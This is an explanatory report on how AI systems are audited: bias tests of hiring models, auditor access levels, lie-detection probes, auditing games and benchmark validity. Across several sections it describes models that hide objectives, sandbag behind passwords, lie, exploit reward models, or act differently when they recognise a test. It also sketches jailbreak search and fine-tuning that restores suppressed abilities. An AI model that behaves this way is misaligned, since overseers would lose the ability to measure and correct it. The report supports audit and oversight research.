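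An audit that looks at race and sex separately may also miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once. Imagine 100 applicants in each of four groups, where a tool passes 30 White men, 30 Black women, 20 White women and 20 Black men. The pass rate is 25% for men, women, Black applicants and White applicants, so the impact ratios for race and sex are both 1, but the ratio for Black men compared with White men is 0.67. There is some evidence of this pattern in practice. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

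Dividing people into more groups makes chance a bigger problem because each group is smaller and there are more comparisons. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, one of 34 impact ratios fell below 0.80. An agent running on a Sonnet model selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of White men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The result was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But it came from only 24 invented profiles, so it is a reason to run a larger test. *AgentFairBench* rightly treats it as a screening result, not as evidence of adverse impact in a deployed system.

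### Two audits of language models

Gao and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers asked 14 language models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen. They tested 13 of the models for differences between men and women in the same way.

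The table shows five of the models. Gaps are in percentage points, and the impact ratios are approximate because they are calculated from rounded callback rates.

| Model | Race gap (White minus Black) | Impact ratio, race | Gender gap (men minus women) | Impact ratio, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 0.98 | +1.92 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 0.99 | −5.80 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 0.99 | −1.85 | 0.97 |
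| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 0.93 | −0.84 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 1.00 | +0.11 | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White candidates and men. None of the later models significantly favoured either group. Nine of them significantly favoured Black candidates, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations, and suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave may be responsible. One old model isn't enough to establish a reversal between generations, and the experiment didn't test whether training changes caused the difference.

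All of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule except Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favor of women, which has a ratio just under 0.80. GPT-3.5-turbo passes easily because its output was "yes" for 91% of candidates, so a two-point gap is proportionally small. The gap is proportionally larger for rejections. The model's rejection rate was about 10% for Black candidates and 8% for White ones, so a Black candidate was roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected.

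All the models received the same short prompt, and results can depend on the prompt. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details about the hiring context produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates, even with simple instructions to avoid bias.

In their own audit, from November 2026, Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive wording as well as name, but work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and then as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher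 for the male versions across all ten combinations of model and role.

Both audits tested GPT-4o-mini. It was more likely to give women a phone screen, but in the role of an ordinary recruiter it estimated men's salaries $899 higher on average. An auditor who looked at only one of these outcomes would have reported bias in only one direction.

### From a disparity to its cause

The male and female versions of the résumés also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" versus "people manager", so the salary gap alone doesn't show that the models gave men higher estimates because of their gender. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 résumés and swapped the wording and the gender markers (name, title and pronouns) separately. With the wording held constant, male markers raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert.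 The wording typical of men's résumés raised it in all four models for both. Where the effect of the gender markers was large enough to detect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

Results for race are harder to interpret, because each group's résumés listed different affiliations and the models did not always identify the group. When Keita and colleagues asked four of the models to do so, the models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. If a model treats Native American candidates like everyone else, it may not have identified them as Native American.

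Matched tests can also miss discrimination that appears in decision records. Suppose a screening tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and more women than men have taken time off to care for children. If an auditor sends in identical résumés under male and female names, the tool will score them the same. The employer's records may still show an impact ratio of 0.75. Both results are correct, because the disparity comes from the rule about employment gaps rather than from the names. Whether that rule is justified depends on whether it predicts good work, which neither test measures.

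An auditor who only wants to measure a gap between two groups may benefit more from additional outputs than from access to the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and found that the number of queries and the computing power for analysis mattered more than internal access for estimating such a gap. But an auditor may need the developer's help to find out which feature of a résumé produced it.

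## How much access an auditor needs

An outsider can estimate a gap in selection rates relatively easily, because the gap depends only on the outputs. It is harder to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use, or whether a developer is passing on the model's real answers. Auditors investigating these questions often ask for more access, and developers often refuse.

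### From outputs to staff interviews

A language model converts text into numbers, processes them in a series of layers and produces a probability for each possible next word. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of this process an auditor can see, and adds a category for information about how the developer built the system.

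| Access | What the auditor gets | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor sends | Comparing answers to matched résumés |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities or the activity of some layers | Seeing how close a "no" was to a "yes" |
| White-box | The weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activity of every layer, and the ability to train the model further | Searching automatically for inputs that make the model fail |
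| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Tracing a bias to the data that caused it |

Outside-the-box access doesn't always come with access to the model. Goyal and colleagues note that when the evaluator METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, it couldn't query the main model involved. For audits of whole companies, Brundage and colleagues would add governance records, interviews with staff and figures on how the company divides its computing power. This evidence could reveal things that testing a model can't, such as managers overruling the safety team.

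Auditors also need enough time with a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little chance to design new ones or investigate odd results.

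The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A model with a significant jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information, and a model with a step change in ability would call for white-box access and comprehensive information. They believe these levels match the code's wording, but the code doesn't define the levels.

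### The argument over black-box audits

As in red teaming, finding no failure is weak evidence that none exists, because a black-box auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much either, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached those answers.

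White-box access lets an auditor search more systematically. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any prompt will make a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent. With access to the model's internals, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to complying, and it may arrive at apparent gibberish that no human tester would have tried. Black-box auditors can sometimes use this method by running the search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed model they are auditing. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

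An auditor who can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, can estimate what a thief could do with stolen weights. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back.

Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only compare many answers, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart from this activity, the model is unlikely to be treating them differently. But a classifier may also fail because it is poor, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

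Their paper establishes that more access makes more techniques possible, but it doesn't measure how much better the resulting audits are. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the necessary minimum because it lets an auditor see how the system would behave in practice, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, since Cen and Alur also leave open when an auditor needs more access.

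Developers' main objection is that access can leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. An evaluator could also misuse what they learn about getting around a safeguard, or might carry know-how from one company to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and training data and user logs may contain personal information. However, limiting auditors to outputs doesn't remove these risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary black-box access to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities.

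In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, Google said that input/output auditing and other methods would always be better than source code access for verifying a system's performance. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue that confidentiality rules could make auditors about as safe as employees, who may be the greater risk because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. They also suspect that developers fear embarrassment and legal liability. The security objection to giving auditors access seems strongest for copies of the weights, because a company can't undo their theft, and is much weaker for documents that an auditor reads on the company's premises.

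### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from extra access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied three resources: how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could make, and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

The fairness task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, using 4 to 100 queries. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

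For the other two tasks, the measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In lie detection, this is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

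Even a lie detector with a high AUROC can flag more honest replies than lies when lies are rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If 100 out of 100,000 replies were lies, it would flag 93 lies and about 7,000 honest replies.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might hide a discriminatory refusal by reporting the decision on another applicant. Goyal and colleagues chose each substitute to be as close as possible to the real input while reversing the prediction. A probe given only predictions stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" or "no" doesn't show which input produced it. On average, adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, the layer nearest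 the output by 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. But the simulated developer handed over genuine internal activity from the wrong input. A real developer might fabricate this activity too, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the probes reached 0.90. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier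 to detect from the text alone.

These figures are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, the average for probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made the probes worse at detecting these other lies. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which wouldn't help when a model lies for another reason. An auditor looking for deception in a new model can't know in advance which kind to train for, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure.

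There are other reasons not to apply the results directly to real audits. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features. The probes didn't allow for choosing the next question based on the last answer, and they included no document review or interviews. Better methods might also achieve more with the same resources. Still, the experiments show that a rule specifying only the level of access can be wasteful for one audit and inadequate for another.

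### Auditing games

An auditing game comes closer to a real investigation. One group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had learned to exploit the quirks of reward models, which score answers during training in place of human judges. They trained it on synthetic documents about 52 such quirks, including a preference for answers that recommend films. It also learned to conceal what it was doing.

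*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports an auditing game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The team that failed could only query the model, while a team with the weights and the training data succeeded. This is some evidence that deeper access helps, but only one team had restricted access, and it lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which of the two it needed.

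People who know the answer can't play again, so Anthropic gave the same game to AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded 42% of the time. The key tools were a search engine for the training data and interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into concepts a person can understand. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not apply to other models.

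Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the auditing game's model using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Black-box methods almost never got it to reveal its objective, although one of them had worked in 11.4% of samples in the original study. An interpretability tool found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited a quirk, such as by adding a needless decimal point, which might have given an auditor a lead. But the researchers didn't run a new game with human teams, so they didn't test whether the original game's result would hold for the rebuilt model.

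*AuditBench* is a larger test, and its results are less favourable to white-box access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that gave the model many varied openings to continue as plain text instead of chat.

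Tools that used the models' internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly in concealment. One such tool pushed the models towards honesty, but they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. The results reflect the agent's skill as well as its access, and it ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The black-box tools also required more access than customers usually get, since few chatbots let a user bypass the chat format.

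*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that conceal an ability during tests, known as sandbagging. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The investigating team spent up to 160 person-hours using prompts, transcripts and internal activity, and classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. With permission to train the models and up to 80 more hours, it classified two correctly, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

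Permission to train the models still helped. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the team couldn't reliably tell which ones were. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, as long as the test reveals its full ability. Revealing that ability may be harder when a model underperforms because of goals it developed by itself, which Taylor and colleagues didn't test.

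### Access without disclosure

The simplest way for a company to protect its secrets during an audit is to have the auditor work on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and Casper and colleagues suggest that AI companies could host auditors in secure rooms in a similar way. The auditor would have full white-box access on the company's machines but couldn't take the weights away. Proposals for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, extend this idea. Secure rooms need no new technology, but they take staff time, and only a confidentiality agreement prevents auditors from repeating what they remember. The auditor also needs some way to confirm that the model in the room is the one customers use.

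An auditor can work remotely through a controlled interface, sending tests to the developer's servers and receiving the results but never the weights. In one version, the auditor develops the test on a mock model with mock data, and the developer then runs it on the real model and data. Companies already offer limited forms of this, such as fine-tuning through an interface. A general version is still a research problem, because some results could allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. The auditor must also trust the developer to run the test on the right model, so the developer could falsify responses in the way Goyal and colleagues simulated.

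Cryptography and special hardware could reduce the need for that trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run the auditor's test on the developer's model without showing either side the other's secrets. It can also certify which program it ran. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools promising but say they probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient for large computations. Enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

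A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. A hiring-software vendor, for example, could prove that its model passes women at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate on a particular set of applications, and keep the model secret. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a procedure for language models:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
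2. The auditor chooses the test inputs.
3. The developer runs the committed model on them and produces a proof of the result.
4. The auditor checks the proof.

The order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test. Producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking each proof took less than half a second. These times cover only some of the models' operations. Proving that a developer carried out the whole training process as it claims still requires too much computation to be practical for large models.

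A proof of this kind is also narrow, because it certifies a property such as accuracy or fairness on a given test dataset, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains. The hiring vendor's proof wouldn't cover applicants unlike those in the test, and it wouldn't show that employers are using the committed model. It also wouldn't help anyone discover problems the auditor hadn't thought to test for, which is much of the reason for wanting white-box access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and judge that the top two aren't yet feasible. The highest would rule out significant deception by the company.

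### Reporting the access

A finding of "no dangerous ability" means little if the evaluator had three days and access only through a chat window, and more if they had a month and permission to fine-tune the model. *Audit Cards* proposes that every evaluation report include a structured summary, called an audit card, so that readers can tell the difference. The card would identify the auditors, describe what they tested and how, and state their access, time, computing power and funding. It would also disclose how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work.

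*Audit Cards* examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, and only seven specified the auditors' access and resources. Of 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, two called for this information. None of the 20 reports specified when its findings would go out of date. The scoring was simple and covered only what the reports disclosed, so a report with a low score may still describe a good evaluation, but readers can't tell. A report could state the level of access and how many days the auditors had in a few lines, and doing so would rarely reveal a trade secret.

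## What a passed test says about behaviour in use

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 requests for help with serious crimes, and an automated judge marks every answer as safe. The developer can conclude that the chatbot is safe to release only if it would also refuse similar requests that the auditor didn't send, the answers marked as safe are harmless, and the chatbot will treat customers the way it treated the auditor. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

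### From the test cases to similar cases

Let p be the probability that the chatbot gives a harmful answer to a request of this kind. If the trials are independent, the probability of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out any value of p that would have made a clean run very unlikely, say with a probability below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, which statisticians call the rule of three, means that after n independent trials without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

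For 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 1 in 1,000, so a chatbot that receives a million requests of this kind could still give up to 1,000 harmful answers. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean trials. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

Test cases are often less independent than they look. If the auditor wrote 30 requests and had a program reword each one 100 times, the chatbot may treat all the versions of a request alike. In the extreme case, the 3,000 tests count as only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%. The rule also fails if the auditor repeats cases that the developer has already fixed.

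The most serious problem is that the test cases may not resemble what users do. The UK's AI Security Institute built a benchmark, RealityTest, to measure whether AI systems admit to being AI. It had people help write the questions because it found that people's own questions were far more diverse than machine-generated ones. When a situation left it unclear whether they were dealing with a machine, only 31% of people asked directly. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. An auditor who tested a system on 3,000 machine-generated questions could find no failures and report a low upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would apply to questions that few people ask.

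Conversations also develop over many turns, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use only single exchanges. A system with no failures on such a benchmark could still fail often in the twentieth message of a conversation.

### What a safety score measures

A score has construct validity if it reflects the property it is supposed to measure, which psychologists call the construct. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested this for part of HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five datasets into one number. The proposed construct was a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or prohibited requests. Four of the datasets might measure it, but on three of them models passed 92–94% of items on average, which leaves little room to tell models apart. The average on the fourth,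 HarmBench, was 67%.

The HarmBench items in the analysis were 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, one number per AI model and the difficulty of each item should be enough to predict which items the model passes. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80% of the results from 81 AI models and predicted the rest. The best version with one number per AI model gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72%. Giving each AI model a separate number for each of the three kinds of request raised this to about 77%.

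The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mainly on whether it memorised the text in training. This difference can make the overall score misleading. A model that refused all 298 of the other requests but reproduced every copyrighted text would pass 75% of the items. So would a model that reproduced no copyrighted text but complied with 100 of the other requests, although the second model would be far more dangerous.

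HELM's developers never promised to measure a single tendency. Stewart and colleagues proposed that construct, and they accept that a combined score can be good enough for ranking overall safety. They also relied on HELM's two AI judges, and HarmBench's original scoring method might have produced a different pattern. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model will help with a chemical weapon needs the results for the chemical weapons items, which the average doesn't show.

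The scoring method can matter even more than the choice of questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five safety benchmarks and scored the answers to each one's prompts with all five scoring methods. They generated each answer only once, so any difference between scores on the same prompts came from the scoring. For the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the average share of unsafe answers from 13 open models was:

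| Scoring method | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

ForbiddenQuestions' judge marks almost any real answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's checks for specific harmful details. Both definitions of harm are defensible, but if the pass mark were no more than 20% unsafe answers, the same set of answers would pass under JailbreakBench's method and fail under the other four. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank whichever prompts and scoring Khan and Hadfield-Menell used, but one model fine-tuned for finance moved nine places out of 13. Rankings agreed fairly well across benchmarks for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate.

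*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled as testing the same ability ranked models consistently. When benchmarks shared a safety label, such as refusal or bias, the correlations between their rankings were often around zero or below. "Passes a refusal benchmark" is therefore too vague a criterion for a safety audit, which has to specify the prompts, the judge and the threshold.

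### What success and failure show about an ability

If a model breaks into a test network, it can do so under the conditions of that test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), or the testers may have written a poor prompt, supplied poor tools or stopped too early. A few runs can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but the case that it lacks one depends, as in red teaming, on how hard the testers tried.

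AISI, part of the British government, published an important example in December 2026. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the AI models started with a connection to the network but no login. They had to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this objective.

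Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs mean, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network and in these conditions is above about 78%.

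The test conditions limit what the results show about real companies. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one important Windows defence because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and was entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services. A router error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test doesn't show that they could have got through the outer defences.

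AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use. The test measured what the models can do, which matters if someone steals the weights or gets around the safeguards. It didn't measure whether an ordinary customer could get the same help, and an auditor who tried to find out would again have to count refusals.

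The finding stands despite these limits. The models did original security research to get through hardened services, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. Some of the test conditions may also have led AISI to underestimate the models, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it presumably had the same advantage from the router error, so the error alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol might still succeed with better tools.

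### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with realistic questions and a valid score can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness", and developers have reported it in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. During a 2025 test of political flattery, which the evaluators admitted was "somewhat clumsy", Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it thought they were testing it (Fortune, 2025, citing Anthropic's system card).

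The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which the research programme MATS and Apollo Research used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Leading models distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did, particularly in tasks where they acted as agents. They also overestimated how often they were being tested, so a model may sometimes behave with a real customer as it would in a test.

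A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment on this. Covert behaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the model's written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks from another transcript. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. But the effect was partial, and deleting a remark may not delete whatever in the model produced it.

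Some tests insert answers the model didn't write into its side of the conversation, for instance to see whether it will continue after it has apparently already misbehaved. Models sometimes notice this as well. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when prompted to look for inserted answers, detected 9–35% of those that opposed its own preferences, with no false alarms. Models also often went back to their usual answer without mentioning that the inserted text wasn't theirs, which an auditor could easily read as evidence that the model corrects its own mistakes.

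A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, published by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues in August 2026, describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. These fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and members of the general public. The identity appeared in an e-mail address and a short memory file, and was irrelevant to the tasks.

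With the well-known AI figures, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with the general public. Claude also graded other answers slightly more harshly and reasoned more often before replying. The shifts were in the same direction but smaller with unknown people from the same organisations. The effect was much larger with a few individuals. With the researcher who leads Claude's character training, stated confidence was 5 points lower, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious.

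The team then compared how 24 models from several developers responded to this researcher's identity and to ordinary ones. Stated confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was significant in 16. Some older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases and GLM-4.6 in 64%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, although their behaviour still shifted. An auditor who relies on the written reasoning to tell whether these newer models have recognised a user will therefore miss most cases, and may have to examine the models' internal activity instead.

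The average shifts are too small to overturn most audit results, and the well-known figures got outright refusals about as often as anyone else. Zhong and colleagues mostly measured what models said about themselves in response to fixed prompts, not how well they did critical work. Still, many safety tests use made-up names and companies, and most keep the user the same throughout. *Social Priors* (2026) found that models' beliefs about their users affect how far the models trust and cooperate with those users, and warns that tests with a fixed user are unlikely to reveal this. Auditors could check for it with little extra effort by rerunning part of a test under different identities.

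### Changes after the audit

An audit describes a system as it was when it was tested. The developer may later retrain the model, change its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and users may find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

A very small change can alter the behaviour that an audit tested. In the RealityTest experiments, one instruction not to reveal that the system was an AI cut disclosure to below 30% even in the best models. A company could add that instruction the day after an audit without changing the model.

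A new version can also appear under an old name. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the later version also completed an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, which is harder to attribute to chance.

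Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding should lapse automatically when one of its stated conditions no longer holds. For the chatbot with 3,000 clean trials, the conditions might name the model version, the standing instructions and the filters. If the developer replaced the model and the auditor ran only 300 new trials, all clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 100 until evidence showed that the old results still applied.

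Deciding which changes should invalidate an audit is difficult. If every edit did, a product that changes weekly would almost never have a valid audit. But a developer who could decide alone would have a reason to call most changes minor. Repeating a small, fixed part of the test after each update would give the auditor some basis for deciding, as long as the developer didn't tune the system to those cases.

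### Sampling real use

One way to avoid both unrealistic tests and evaluation awareness is to examine what the system does with real users. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that test environments can't be trusted alone and that auditors must sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its user study, objects that random sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Krywko reports both views in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article.

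Chiodo's argument is strong for common problems. A random sample of conversations is drawn from actual use, so finding no failures in 3,000 of them would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for that period, provided the reviewers can recognise failures. Steinhardt's own study supports the worry about tests, since the models he examined responded differently depending on who was asking.

Sampling conversations works badly for rare and serious problems. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a request for help with a biological weapon. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has only a 3% chance of including even one, so an auditor who finds no problems in the sample learns almost nothing about how the model handles such requests. In a designed test, the auditor can send the model 3,000 such requests before release, when nobody has yet come to harm.

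An auditor can also combine the two methods to estimate the total number of harmful answers, which neither method could do alone. If usage records show that such requests make up 1 in 100,000 conversations, and a designed test shows that at most 1 in 1,000 of them get a harmful answer, then a service with a billion conversations a month would receive 10,000 such requests and give at most about ten harmful answers. This estimate depends on the test requests resembling the real ones, which is doubtful when people with bad intentions keep trying new wording.

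Developers can also build tests from real work. OpenAI checked the alignment of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Tasks like these should be harder to tell from ordinary use than scenarios a tester invents. But they still come from the past, so Steinhardt's objection also applies to them. A company's own engineers may also use an agent differently from its customers.

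Continuous monitoring extends sampling over time. Brundage and colleagues suggest automated checks for whatever changes quickly, such as a model's answers through its public interface or the settings it runs under. They would reserve detailed periodic reviews for what changes slowly, such as company governance, and add a new review after a major release or a serious incident. The main benefit is that monitoring can reveal, months before the next scheduled audit, that an update has changed the system's behaviour.

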